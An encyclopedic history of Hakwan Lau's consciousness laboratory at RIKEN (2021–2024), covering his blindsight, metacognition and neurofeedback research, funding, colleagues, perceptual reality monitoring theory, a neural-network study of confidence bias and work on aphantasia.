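# Hakwan Lau's Laboratory for Consciousness at RIKEN: founding and history

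## Lau's research before RIKEN: Oxford, Columbia, UCLA and Hong Kong

The cognitive neuroscientist Hakwan Lau led the Laboratory for Consciousness from July 2021 to August 2024. The laboratory, which has since closed, was at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science near Tokyo, part of Japan's state-funded research institute RIKEN.

The laboratory studied subjective experience, or what it is like for someone to see, feel or imagine something, and the brain mechanisms behind it. Lau had worked on that problem for about fifteen years before he came to Japan. All ten papers that the RIKEN Center for Brain Science lists as the group's selected publications come from research outside RIKEN.

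Lau's career took him from Hong Kong to Oxford, London, New York, Los Angeles, Hong Kong again and then Japan, but some of these periods overlapped. He began his London post before he finished at Oxford, and he was still a professor in Los Angeles during his second period in Hong Kong.

### Hong Kong, Oxford and London, 1998 to 2007

Lau studied cognitive science at the University of Hong Kong from 1998 to 2001. A philosopher supervised his undergraduate thesis, "The Problem of Division of Phenomenal Labour". He then went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship and wrote a doctorate on the brain mechanisms of spontaneous action under the neuroscientist Richard Passingham and R. D. Rogers. In his CV, Lau dates the doctorate from 2001 to 2005 and his postdoctoral fellowship at the Wellcome Trust Centre for Neuroimaging in London from 2004 to 2007. Passingham also supervised him in London, where they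 began working on a puzzle about vision.

The puzzle was blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can guess what is there far better than chance when an experimenter insists. *A little history goes a long way* recounts how the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz measured this split with what he called commentary keys, which the patient pressed after each forced guess to indicate whether he had seen anything. Some patients are right more than 80 per cent of the time while believing they are guessing.

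Blindsight matters for brain imaging because seeing something and responding to it correctly normally go together. If a region is more active when people report seeing a shape, the cause may be the experience or only better processing of the shape on those trials. To isolate the experience, an experimenter needs two conditions with equal accuracy but unequal awareness.

Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, created such a pair in healthy volunteers. Each trial briefly showed a square or a diamond, followed by a mask, a larger figure whose inner edge fits around the target and makes it hard to see. Volunteers reported which shape had appeared and whether they had seen it or guessed. With this kind of mask, accuracy first falls and then recovers as the delay between target and mask grows, so a short delay and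 a long one can produce the same score. Volunteers identified the shape about equally well at delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but at 33 milliseconds they more often said that they had guessed.

Only the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (area 46), in the upper outer part of the frontal lobe, was more active at the longer delay. The parietal cortex, further back, had featured just as prominently in earlier studies of awareness, but here it showed no significant difference even at lenient statistical thresholds, according to extracts published in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006). Parietal activity did differ between correct and incorrect answers. Lau and Passingham suggested that some of the earlier parietal findings had reflected performance, and that the prefrontal cortex matters for the subjective experience of seeing, a view Lau has held in some form ever since.

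The behavioural effect is repeatable, but its meaning is disputed. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, ran the same task with 30 students and got the same pattern at 35 and 105 milliseconds. They pointed out that the displays look different at the two delays. At the short delay, the eye fuses target and mask into one image, in which four small black triangles reveal the shape, so a person can work out the answer without seeing a square or a diamond. At the long delay, the shape itself is visible. People may therefore have been answering "seen or guessed?" about two different things. Jannati and Di Lollo then had 22 other students find which side of a dot pattern was missing a dot, a task with the same single cue at every delay. Awareness no longer differed between delays with equal accuracy.

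That is a null result from a different task, and Jannati and Di Lollo describe their account of how the triangles lower awareness reports as speculative. But in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, Balsdon and Azzopardi reached a similar conclusion after repeating the original experiment. They scored both accuracy and awareness with measures that discount a person's general readiness to say "seen", and the effect disappeared. The objection also extends to patients with blindsight. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* describes the view that these patients have weak conscious vision and are cautious about reporting it. If these critics are right, the prefrontal activity reported in 2006 may have reflected how people decided what to report, which is a narrower finding than a correlate of experience.

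### Columbia: a measure of metacognition

Lau moved to Columbia University in New York as an assistant professor in autumn 2007 and became an associate professor in 2012. He was also an external principal investigator at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands from 2010 and a visiting teacher at UCLA in 2012–13.

His group at Columbia worked on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes. Researchers usually study this by asking people how confident they are in each answer and checking whether they are more confident when they are right. The obvious statistic, a correlation between confidence and accuracy, is flawed because it changes with temperament and with the difficulty of the task. A shy person who rates every answer "unsure" will seem to have no insight. If the task is so hard that people answer purely at random, they cannot tell their right answers from their wrong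 ones, because they got the right ones by luck.

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, built a measure that takes both into account. It starts from signal detection theory, which treats each glimpse of a stimulus as a noisy number inside the observer. The numbers for each of the two stimuli scatter around a different average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, d′ (d-prime). With d′ = 2.0 and no bias towards either answer, an observer is right about 84 per cent of the time.

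The same theory predicts how good the confidence ratings can be. Suppose this observer sets the bar so as to be confident on 59 per cent of the correct answers. If none of the evidence goes to waste, confidence should then accompany only 14 per cent of the errors. A real person with the same d′ might be confident on 59 per cent of the correct answers and 24 per cent of the errors. An ideal rater would produce those figures with a d′ of 1.5, and so this person's meta-d′ is 1.5. Dividing one by the other gives metacognitive efficiency:

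meta-d′ / d′ = 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75

A value of 1 is ideal. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) interpret a lower value as meaning that some of the evidence available for the decision, in this case a quarter, did not reach the confidence judgement. Some researchers prefer the difference, meta-d′ − d′ (here −0.5), because the ratio becomes erratic when d′ is small. In Maniscalco and Lau's visual task, people's values were close to 1 but significantly below it.

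Meta-d′ spread quickly, helped by free software that Maniscalco still distributes in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*. Fleming and Lau acknowledge that a low score can come from either extra noise in the evidence or a standard of confidence that varies from trial to trial, and that meta-d′ cannot distinguish the two. The measure also does not capture experience. Drawing conclusions about consciousness from confidence requires a further premise, such as the higher-order theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the mind in some way represents or monitors that state.

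### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Brain imaging shows which regions are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. In 2010 Rounis, Maniscalco, Lau and colleagues tested this by disrupting the region that Lau and Passingham had picked out, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the cortex. They applied twenty seconds of rapid pulses to each side, which were meant to dampen the region's activity for a while. Twenty volunteers judged whether a diamond had appeared to the left or the right of a square and rated each view "clear" or "unclear". A computer adjusted the contrast to keep everyone near 75 per cent correct. Compared with sham stimulation, real stimulation lowered meta-d′ − d′ by about 0.4 and left accuracy unchanged.

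Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues at the University of Sussex tried to repeat this in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* (2017). They tested 90 volunteers in five groups, each stimulated at a different site, and replaced the sham with real pulses to the crown of the head. They found no impairment in any group. In a second experiment with 27 people, they looked for anyone whose metacognition dropped after prefrontal stimulation but held steady after stimulation of the crown. None of the 17 with usable data showed this pattern.

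The result depended on whose data counted as usable. Bor and colleagues had discarded anyone whose rate of hits or false alarms was below 5 or above 95 per cent, because near those extremes a tiny change in behaviour changes meta-d′ sharply. The rule removed 27 of the 90 people in the first experiment, and it would have removed 13 of the 20 in the 2010 study. When Bor and colleagues put the discarded people back, they found a significant difference (p = 0.037, one-tailed), which they regarded as an artefact of bad data.

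Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, replied on behalf of the original finding. Maniscalco was an author of the 2010 paper and Peters a former postdoc of Lau's; Lau did not sign the reply. They simulated the first Sussex experiment a thousand times with a real effect and a thousand times without one. Discarding people barely changed the rate of false positives (4.6 per cent without exclusions, 4.8 with them). They then counted how often a significant result vanished after exclusions, as it had at Sussex. This happened in 8.9 per cent of the runs with a real effect and 2.9 per cent of the runs without. For a reader who began at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

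0.089 / (0.089 + 0.029) ≈ 0.75

or a 75 per cent chance that the effect is real.

Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Response to Ruby et al*. They wrote that they had excluded people because the measure breaks down at the extremes, and that measurements that no longer track metacognition should be discarded whatever the effect on error rates. They also objected that Ruby and colleagues had modelled the simulated volunteers on the 2010 data. Their strongest points were that the significant result came mostly from an unexplained improvement in the control group, and that it was no longer significant under two other ways of estimating meta-d′ (p = 0.66 and 0.65).

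Those last figures make it hard to count the Sussex data as a hidden replication. But the simulations do weaken the null result, because an experiment of that design would have detected a real effect only 30 to 41 per cent of the time. Later results have been mixed. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness*, again found no effect on the original task. In the same volunteers, prefrontal stimulation did reduce metacognitive efficiency for illusory figures, shapes that people see although no complete outline is there. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces*, a 2020 study, reported that the lateral prefrontal cortex plays a causal role when people judge faces. There is therefore some causal evidence that the prefrontal cortex supports metacognition, but the 2010 result has not held up on its original task.

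### UCLA, Hong Kong and the collaboration with ATR

UCLA hired Lau as an associate professor in the summer of 2014 and made him a full professor in 2018, a post he held until the summer of 2021. From the autumn of 2017 to the summer of 2020, he was on leave from UCLA for a fixed-term appointment at the University of Hong Kong. *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues, 2018) lists his affiliations as UCLA, the University of Hong Kong and ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, Japan, where Mitsuo Kawato's group had developed decoded neurofeedback.

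Decoded neurofeedback rewards people for producing a chosen pattern of brain activity without telling them what the pattern stands for. A computer first learns from brain scans which pattern goes with a particular image. The participant then lies in the scanner and is told to regulate their brain activity "somehow". The reward increases as their activity gets closer to the target, and people get better at producing the pattern by trial and error. ATR had applied the method to several mental processes, including perceptual confidence (*The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*).

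In 2016, Ai Koizumi, a former postdoc of Lau's, and colleagues used the technique to reduce fear. They first taught volunteers to fear two images, then rewarded the brain pattern for one of them over three daily sessions. The bodily fear response to that image declined, although the volunteers had not seen it during the training. To treat a fear of snakes, for example, the computer would have to learn the patient's brain pattern for a snake, which requires the patient to look at snakes repeatedly. The treatment was meant to spare patients that exposure. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* identifies this as a fundamental problem for clinical use.

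Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues avoided showing fearful participants the animals they feared by using other people's brain activity. "Surrogate" participants who did not mind the pictures viewed 3,600 images of 30 kinds of animal and 10 kinds of object. A technique called hyperalignment then translated between one person's activity patterns and another's, which let the researchers infer how a fearful participant's brain would respond to a snake without showing them one. The participants had common fears but were not patients with a diagnosis. Each feared at least two animals, and the researchers rewarded the pattern for one, the target, and kept the other as a comparison. Afterwards, the target animal provoked a weaker skin response (a measure of sweating) and less activity in the amygdala, a deep brain structure that reacts to threat.

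Both are physiological measures, and someone can sweat less at the sight of a spider but feel just as frightened. As a consciousness researcher, Lau had particular reason to insist on that distinction. The preprint by Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2017) was titled *Towards an Unconscious Neurotherapy for Common Fears*, but the published title replaced "neurotherapy" with the more modest "intervention". However, because participants do not know which animal is the target, the design lets researchers run a double-blind trial with a built-in control, which is rare in psychological treatment.

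The team announced in March 2018 that it was ready to try the method on people with phobias, as Medical Xpress reported in *Toward an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (2018). A trial started at UCLA that October, with American public funding and Kawato as a consultant. It enrolled 23 people and ended in June 2022, according to the registry site PlainTrial. Lau had by then been in Japan for almost a year. Cushing, Lau and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*. Every participant had at least two animal phobias. After the training, the amygdala responded less to the target animal, but not measurably less to the other one.

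This is early evidence that the method reaches its biological target, but the trial had few patients and its main measure was the amygdala's response, so it doesn't show whether patients' lives get easier. UCLA has registered a second trial for 60 people, *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement*. It is designed to compare three doses of training and to examine whether a weaker amygdala response goes with less avoidance of the feared animal and less self-reported fear, both immediately after training and four weeks later.

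## The laboratory at RIKEN, 2021 to 2024

On 29 April 2021, Lau told a mailing list for vision scientists that he would move from UCLA to RIKEN that summer or autumn (Lau, 2021, *multiple postdoc positions near Tokyo (7T MRI, transcranial brain stimulations)*). He wanted postdocs interested in mental imagery, conscious perception, metacognition, attention or visual working memory (keeping in mind something one has just seen). The positions would last several years and come with "ample technical and logistical support".

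### Planned experiments and equipment

Lau planned to scan people with layer-specific functional MRI at 7 tesla. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Many research scanners have a magnetic field of 3 tesla and divide the brain into cubes two or three millimetres wide. The cortex is only a few millimetres thick, so a single cube can span most or all of its six layers. The stronger signal at 7 tesla allows cubes less than a millimetre wide, small enough to compare deep, middle and upper layers.

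That comparison is useful for studying imagery. In the primary visual cortex, signals from the eyes arrive mainly in the middle layers, while signals from higher regions arrive mainly above and below them. When someone imagines an apple with their eyes closed, the active layers can suggest where the signal came from.

The notice also mentioned transcranial magnetic stimulation, which Lau and his colleagues had used in their 2010 experiment on metacognition, and focused ultrasound, which stimulates a small target in the brain by sending sound waves through the skull. Ultrasound can reach deeper structures than magnetic pulses, which weaken quickly with distance from the coil and act mostly on cortex near the surface.

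These were plans, and the laboratory's own pages later described its methods only as brain stimulation and neuroimaging. But *Lau Hakwan*, an entry in KAKEN, the database of Japanese public research grants, lists "ultra-high field fMRI" as a keyword for a project that began in the 2023 fiscal year. The term usually means scanning at 7 tesla or more, so such scanning was still part of Lau's plans two years after the move.

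The RIKEN Center for Brain Science (CBS) named mental imagery as a particular focus of the laboratory. Lau's team wanted to learn what causes aphantasia, the lack of voluntary visual imagery, and how it affects memory. They also hoped to use their findings to help treat hallucinations and trauma-related flashbacks. On the Japanese version of its page, CBS called aphantasia 幻視 (*genshi*), which means visual hallucination, nearly the opposite.

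### Name, dates and staff

The laboratory's official English name was "Laboratory for Consciousness". It is sometimes called the "Consciousness and Metacognition Lab", but that was the name of Lau's group at UCLA. Its Japanese name was *意識機構研究チーム* (*ishiki kikō kenkyū chīmu*), "research team on the mechanisms of consciousness". The laboratory was on RIKEN's campus in Wako, a city just outside Tokyo.

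Lau's CV lists him as a team leader, RIKEN's title for a scientist who heads a laboratory, from July 2021 to August 2024. However, another biography puts his departure from UCLA and the start of the new group in 2022. It appears in *The End of Consciousness*, the SAGE Center's announcement of a lecture by Lau at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Lau probably moved to RIKEN in 2021. His recruitment notice gives that year, and he wrote it before he moved, so he could not have misremembered the date. His CV lists his UCLA professorship as ending that summer. *Hakwan Lau, Bio*, from the Institute for Basic Science, the South Korean institute he joined next, also gives 2021, as does a report of his appointment in SKKU News (2024), from the university where he became a professor. These two sources are weaker evidence because both probably relied on details Lau supplied.

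The end date is more certain. Lau took up the Korean post on 1 September 2024, as SKKU News reported two days later. He kept a visiting position at RIKEN, which his CV dates from September 2024 to March 2025, the last month of the Japanese fiscal year. He last updated the CV in October 2024, so March 2025 was a planned end date.

RIKEN's website does not reliably show when the laboratory closed. In 2025 it still listed Lau as team leader, with a RIKEN e-mail address. RIKEN's *Center for Brain Science (CBS)*, which dates from December 2025 or later, does not include the laboratory in its list of research groups.

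RIKEN's *Laboratory for Consciousness* page lists three people besides Lau: the postdoctoral researchers Yijun Ge and Alexei Dawes, and the technical staff member Hin Ming Matthew Leung. RIKEN was also advertising for another technician. The page includes a news item from November 2023, so the list probably dates from the group's later period and may omit people who had already left.

Lau's previous group was much larger. The old website of the Hakwan Lau Lab lists nine people besides him at UCLA, mostly postdocs and graduate students, and two more students in Hong Kong, though Lau notes that one person on the list never quite worked there. Part of the difference may be that RIKEN is not a university, and the graduate students who work there come from universities through special schemes. The list for the Laboratory for Consciousness includes no students.

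### Funding

RIKEN receives an operating grant from the Japanese state and divides it among its research centres. Before the 2023 fiscal year, RIKEN's executives held hearings with the centres and then drew up an allocation policy that put research costs first. Every research division received more than the year before, although energy prices were rising and the yen was weak. This account comes from RIKEN's report on itself in the science ministry's yearly evaluation of the institute, MEXT's *国立研究開発法人理化学研究所の令和４年度における業務の実績に関する評価* (2023), but the ministry endorsed it.

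This system lets a team leader run a laboratory on money from the centre without first winning a grant for each project. The hearings covered whole centres, so they do not show how much Lau's team received.

RIKEN's terms of employment also differed from those at UCLA, where Lau had tenure. RIKEN had limited the total number of years a researcher could spend on successive contracts, but in the 2022 fiscal year it decided to abolish the limit. In the same evaluation, MEXT relayed a request from its advisory council that RIKEN do more to get excellent foreign scientists to settle there as laboratory heads. Lau left about a year later.

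In the United States, he had depended on project grants. The two largest came from separate parts of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research:

| Grant | Funder | Years | Direct costs as first budgeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Neural Basis of Metacognition | National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke | 2014–2019 | US$1,250,000 |
| Treating Phobia with Multivoxel Neuro-Reinforcement | National Institute of Mental Health | 2018–2023 | US$1,249,723 |

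Direct costs cover the research itself, not the university's overheads. The second grant paid for the neurofeedback trial at UCLA, and Lau led it only until 2021, the year he left. Four smaller dollar grants from the US Air Force and private foundations also began while he was at UCLA. The six grants total about US$3.25 million.

The CV lists no new research grants from the RIKEN years. The only award it lists from that time is a 2022 prize from ATR for a paper Lau co-wrote before the move.

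But the CV omits a grant to Lau that KAKEN lists for the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years. The grant was for a project on treating depression by using decoded neurofeedback to change how people predict rewards. Its category supports individual research fellows, and the only other person on the project is Konstantin Demin, who is not on RIKEN's list of the laboratory's staff. The entry records no joint publications by the two. Even with this grant, Lau had far less outside funding on record in Japan than in Los Angeles. RIKEN's core funding would not appear in a list of grants, so the laboratory was not necessarily poor.

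### Colleagues and neighbours in Japan

Lau already knew several researchers in Japan when he arrived. Three of the former trainees on his CV lead research or teach there: Aurelio Cortese at ATR, Ai Koizumi at Sony Computer Science Laboratories in Tokyo and Kiyo Miyoshi at Kyoto University.

ATR is the best-documented partner, and the partnership predates the laboratory. ATR's *意識下の強化学習能力をメタ認知で開花させる* (2020), a press release issued with UCLA, announced an experiment by Cortese, Lau and ATR's Mitsuo Kawato on whether people can learn to use information in their brain activity that they are unaware of. This work won the 2022 prize.

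Two papers from 2024 are good evidence that Lau kept working with ATR after he moved, but they do not show that the partners ran experiments together in Wako. In *Modulating Subjective Pain Perception with Decoded MNI-space Neurofeedback*, Berman, Cushing and colleagues (2024) adapted ATR's software to train volunteers to change a brain pattern that predicts how much pain they report. Kawato and Cortese were among the authors, and Lau was the corresponding author, with a RIKEN address, but the 16 participants were scanned at the Montreal General Hospital. The phobia trial that Cushing and colleagues published the same year also has authors from RIKEN and ATR, and it took place at UCLA. One author of the pain study, Choong-Wan Woo, worked at the Korean centre that Lau joined later that year.

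Some of Lau's neighbours at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science (CBS) studied related subjects. A CBS list from around the 2024 fiscal year gives keywords for each laboratory. The keywords for Kentaro Miyamoto's team, which also works with primates, include "imagination" and "metacognition", two of Lau's interests. "Consciousness" is listed for both Masanori Murayama's team, which studies mice, and Yoshihiro Yoshihara's, which studies smell. Masako Tamaki's team studies sleep and dreaming. Shared keywords are weak evidence of contact, since two teams can use the same word for very different research.

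Somewhat more evidence connects Lau with Kazuhisa Shibata, whose team studies how conscious and subconscious processes interact in the human brain. RIKEN's Laboratory for Human Cognition and Learning lists a paper that Shibata wrote with Lau, Koizumi and Kawato before Lau's time at RIKEN.

On 2 July 2022, Lau and Rebecca Keogh of Macquarie University in Australia chaired a two-hour symposium, *Mechanisms for Subjective Experience*, at the Japanese neuroscience congress NEURO2022. Besides the two chairs, the speakers were Miyamoto, Kawato, Tadashi Isa of Kyoto University and Li Zhaoping of the University of Tübingen. Lau had therefore brought together people from CBS, ATR and abroad within a year of his arrival. Miyamoto's co-authors on the work he presented, however, were from London and Oxford, not Lau's team.

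Lau had given a seminar in May at Japan's National Institute for Physiological Sciences. According to the abstract (*Takemura Lab Seminar*, 2022), he argued that part of what it is like to see red is to see it as more similar to orange than to yellow.

A large Japanese programme called "Qualia Structure" pursued a similar idea from October 2020 to March 2023, on a government grant for research groups. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The programme's members tried to describe them mathematically, using people's judgements of how similar two experiences are. Koizumi joined in 2021. Qualia Structure's *Research Area Newsletter (No. 5)* (2023) summarises the programme's meetings, talks and publications, including a talk by one member, Makiko Yamada, at Consciousness Club Tokyo. The newsletter does not mention Lau.

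Theoretical differences may have played a part. Some members worked on integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that consciousness is the degree to which a system's causal structure is integrated, and Lau is one of its critics. But the programme did have ties to CBS. The newsletter lists a 2021 paper on a new microscope for recording many neurons at once, which Murayama wrote with the programme's Masafumi Oizumi.

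## The research programme: experience, confidence and mental imagery

Lau had worked out his main theory, perceptual reality monitoring, before he came to Japan. Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* lists a 2019 preprint on it. His 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust* (Oxford University Press), which mixes theory and memoir, explains it at length. He also presented it in several talks while at RIKEN.

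### How perceptual reality monitoring works

Activity in the visual cortex can come from the eyes, memory or imagination, or it can be random noise. Lau proposes that a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex sorts this activity automatically, and that experience depends on the result.

When someone looks at a red apple, the pattern of activity in their visual cortex overlaps more with the pattern for orange than with the pattern for green. The pattern therefore carries information about how similar red is to every other colour the person could see. In *Why Some Intelligent Agents are Conscious*, a talk to Consciousness Club Tokyo, Lau described this information as subjective because it reflects which stimuli the person can tell apart, regardless of how physically similar those stimuli are.

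The monitor then judges whether the pattern is a reliable sign of the world at that moment. According to Phillips and Brown's 2022 review, which shares the book's title, *In Consciousness We Trust*, Lau models this step on a generative adversarial network, a pair of AI systems in which one produces fake images and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Lau's monitor does the discriminator's job. If it judges the activity reliable, it tags it as perception. The tag includes something like an address for the activity, and similar stimuli have similar addresses, so the monitor gets the information about similarity without copying the image. Lau thinks this partly explains why experiences are hard to put into words.

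Once tagged, the signal has what philosophers call assertoric force, meaning that the person is inclined to believe there is a red apple in front of them. People can resist this inclination, as they do when they watch a magic trick, but the trick still looks real. For Lau, having an experience is "nothing more than" qualitative information acquiring this force. On his account, the visual signal in blindsight is good enough to guide a guess but is never tagged.

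Lau presents his theory as a middle position between global and local theories of consciousness. In global theories, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as memory, planning and speech. In local theories, certain activity in the sensory areas is enough. In Lau's theory, consciousness requires the sensory activity and some prefrontal monitoring, but no broadcast.

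### Machines, animals and other objections

In 2017 Lau wrote about conscious machines with Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate of the global view, and Sid Kouider. Their article in *Science*, *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, distinguished two functions: making information available throughout a system, and monitoring the system's own processing. They concluded that the AI of the time mostly did what the human brain does unconsciously.

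At RIKEN, Lau emphasised monitoring. In his Tokyo talk, he described an intelligent agent with three parts: sensory coding that captures similarity, a monitor, and a general reasoning system that the monitor informs. He suggested that this design has computational benefits and that consciousness might have arisen as a byproduct. In *Subjective Experience as Implicit Metacognition*, Lau (2022) concluded that not all robots are conscious, but that engineers could in principle build some that are. By this standard, intelligent behaviour alone would not make a machine conscious.

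Phillips and Brown find the resulting position unusual. Lau criticises global theories for implying that very simple programs and robots may be conscious, yet he accepts that a fairly simple robot with the right monitor would be. He is also sceptical about consciousness in many animals. But animals without a prefrontal cortex presumably have senses as noisy as ours, and they get around well. If they filter the noise in some other way, it is unclear why that filter would not produce experience too. Lau is a functionalist, who holds that only the information processing matters, so he cannot rule out an animal's filter merely because it is in a different part of the brain.

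Phillips and Brown also consider the theory unfinished. Lau says little about the monitor's computations beyond the comparison with adversarial networks, and he does not specify whether it tags single neurons, populations or whole stages of processing. Imagination is a further difficulty, because people experience what they imagine without believing it is in front of them. Besides separating perception from noise, the monitor would need another tag for imagination, and probably one for memory. Even a complete account might leave the basic puzzle unsolved, since one can conceive of a "zombie" that has the monitor but no experience.

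They also object to Lau's practice of holding accuracy equal while awareness differs, as in his 2006 experiment with Passingham. Others may think that the capacity to perform a task is part of being conscious, much as being recognised is part of being famous. Equalising accuracy would then remove part of the difference in consciousness that the experiment was meant to study.

Lau is not known to have published a reply to the review, but he had already debated one of its main points. Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is degraded conscious vision. Matthias Michel and Lau answered him in the same journal, and Phillips responded.

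Some later evidence supports the idea of a monitor. Nakamura and Lau's *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (2025) discussed an experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues on how people decide whether they are seeing something or only imagining it. The decision depended on signals that higher regions monitor in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain. Lau's theory requires this kind of mechanism, but it is a further claim that the mechanism produces experience rather than a judgement about where an experience came from.

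### A neural network with human-like confidence

The most detailed study to carry the laboratory's name used computer models and had no human participants. It examined what psychologists call the positive evidence bias, in which people judge their confidence as though they counted only the evidence for the answer they chose. Suppose a blurry image gives someone 10 units of evidence that it shows a 4 and 4 units that it shows a 6, while another image gives 20 units for the 4 and 14 for the 6. The difference is 6 units both times, and people do equally well on both images, but they are more confident about the second, which looks irrational.

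Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, investigated whether the bias would appear in a neural network trained only to classify images and to predict whether its answers were right. They trained 100 copies of the network on handwritten digits, varying the contrast and adding different amounts of noise. The network's first six layers reduced each image to 100 numbers. One output layer used those numbers to name the digit, and another used them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. During training, the target for the second output was 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one.

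They then tested versions of the network on two digits laid over each other. The networks had to pick the digit with the higher contrast. In one condition the contrasts were 0.5 and 0.27, and in the other they were 1.0 and 0.70. The networks got about 75 per cent right in both conditions, but their confidence was higher in the second. The same bias appeared in a 55-layer network trained on colour photographs, and in a network that learned from rewards and could opt out of a decision for a small, certain reward. That network opted out less often when the positive evidence was stronger.

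This happens because each training image contained only one digit. A bold 4 provides a lot of evidence for "4" and a faint one provides little, but neither looks much like a 6. Evidence for the right answer therefore varies more than evidence for the wrong one.

A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Let the evidence for the digit that is present average m, with a standard deviation of s, and let the evidence for the absent digit average zero, with a standard deviation of w. If an image gives x units of evidence for a 4 and y units for a 6, and the two digits are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

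log odds of a 4 = (x − y) × [m/s² + ½(x + y)(1/w² − 1/s²)]

When s and w are equal, the last term disappears and only the balance, x − y, matters. When s is larger, the total matters as well. With m = 10 and both standard deviations at 10, the two images in the example each justify 65 per cent confidence. If w is 5 instead, the first image justifies 87 per cent and the second 97 per cent, so it is correct to be more confident in the second.

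Webb and colleagues checked this explanation by using another network to compress each training image to two numbers. The points for each digit formed an elongated cloud, and the clouds for two digits lay at an average angle of 51 degrees to each other. An ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of these distributions, showed the same bias. It accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the networks' confidence, close to the maximum of about 90 per cent. A rule that counted only the evidence for the chosen answer accounted for 82 per cent, and the balance of evidence accounted for 42 per cent.

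They also changed the training. In this test, the networks saw single digits that were either faint with little noise or bold with a lot of noise, matched so that accuracy was equal for both kinds.

| What varied in the training images | Confidence in bold, noisy digits compared with faint, clean ones |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise, independently | Higher by 0.05 |
| Contrast only | Higher by 0.27 |
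| Noise only | Lower |
| Contrast and noise, in a fixed ratio | No difference |

This is strong evidence that the bias in the networks came from their training. The link to natural vision is weaker. In RIKEN's *Artificial intelligence shares our confidence bias* (2023), Lau said that the model learns from "the noise structure of natural images". But the researchers had added the noise themselves, as ordinary random variation in each pixel, and had drawn the contrasts evenly from a range they chose. They showed that the bias makes sense if contrast varies, as it surely does in the real world, but they did not measure how much it varies there. *Priors for natural image statistics inform confidence in perceptual decisions* (2025) came closer to that question by comparing people's confidence with the distributions of simple features in natural images, and reported that people do draw on knowledge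 of those distributions.

The networks also had mixed success as models of the brain. To imitate blindsight, Webb and colleagues cut the activity in the first layer to 1 per cent of its normal level. The networks could still tell digits apart, but their confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This reproduces the metacognitive side of blindsight, but leaves open whether anything in the networks corresponds to not seeing. Adding noise to the last layer before the outputs impaired metacognition more than accuracy. This matches the result of a 2010 experiment with magnetic stimulation, but that result is disputed. Damage to the same layer did not selectively impair confidence, although some prefrontal injuries do so in people. The networks lack the brain's feedback connections and its division into specialised regions.

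Other models can produce the same bias in different ways. Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, including Lau, had explained it in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits* (2021) by separate groups of neurons for decisions and for confidence, which differ in how strongly they inhibit one another. In the digit networks, however, the sign of a single internal quantity determined the choice, and its distance from zero determined the confidence. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024), Shekhar and Rahnev tested the possibility that a stronger stimulus makes the internal responses both further apart and more variable. Webb and colleagues recommend recording from individual neurons in decision-making areas, which could help to decide between these accounts.

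Much of this work predates the laboratory. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues had already reported the bias and the effects of changing the training in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Model of Decision Confidence* (2021), which lists Lau at UCLA. They presented that earlier version at a conference in late July 2021, the month he started at RIKEN. The ideal observer and the simulated brain damage came later. RIKEN described the team as "RIKEN-led", but the first author, Taylor Webb, was at UCLA, and the paper lists five institutions for its five authors.

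### Aphantasia: absent imagery or unseen imagery?

About 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, according to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (Speed, Geraerds and McRae, 2025). When asked to picture a friend's face, they know what the friend looks like but report no mental image. The condition interested Lau's laboratory because it might separate visual processing from visual experience, as blindsight seems to.

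Alexei Dawes studied aphantasia in Australia before becoming a postdoc in the laboratory. For *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* (2020), Dawes, Keogh and colleagues gave questionnaires to 267 people with the condition and two comparison groups. On a visual imagery scale from 16 to 80, the people with aphantasia averaged 18 and the main comparison group averaged 58. Those with aphantasia also reported fewer dreams and less vivid memories, but normal spatial abilities.

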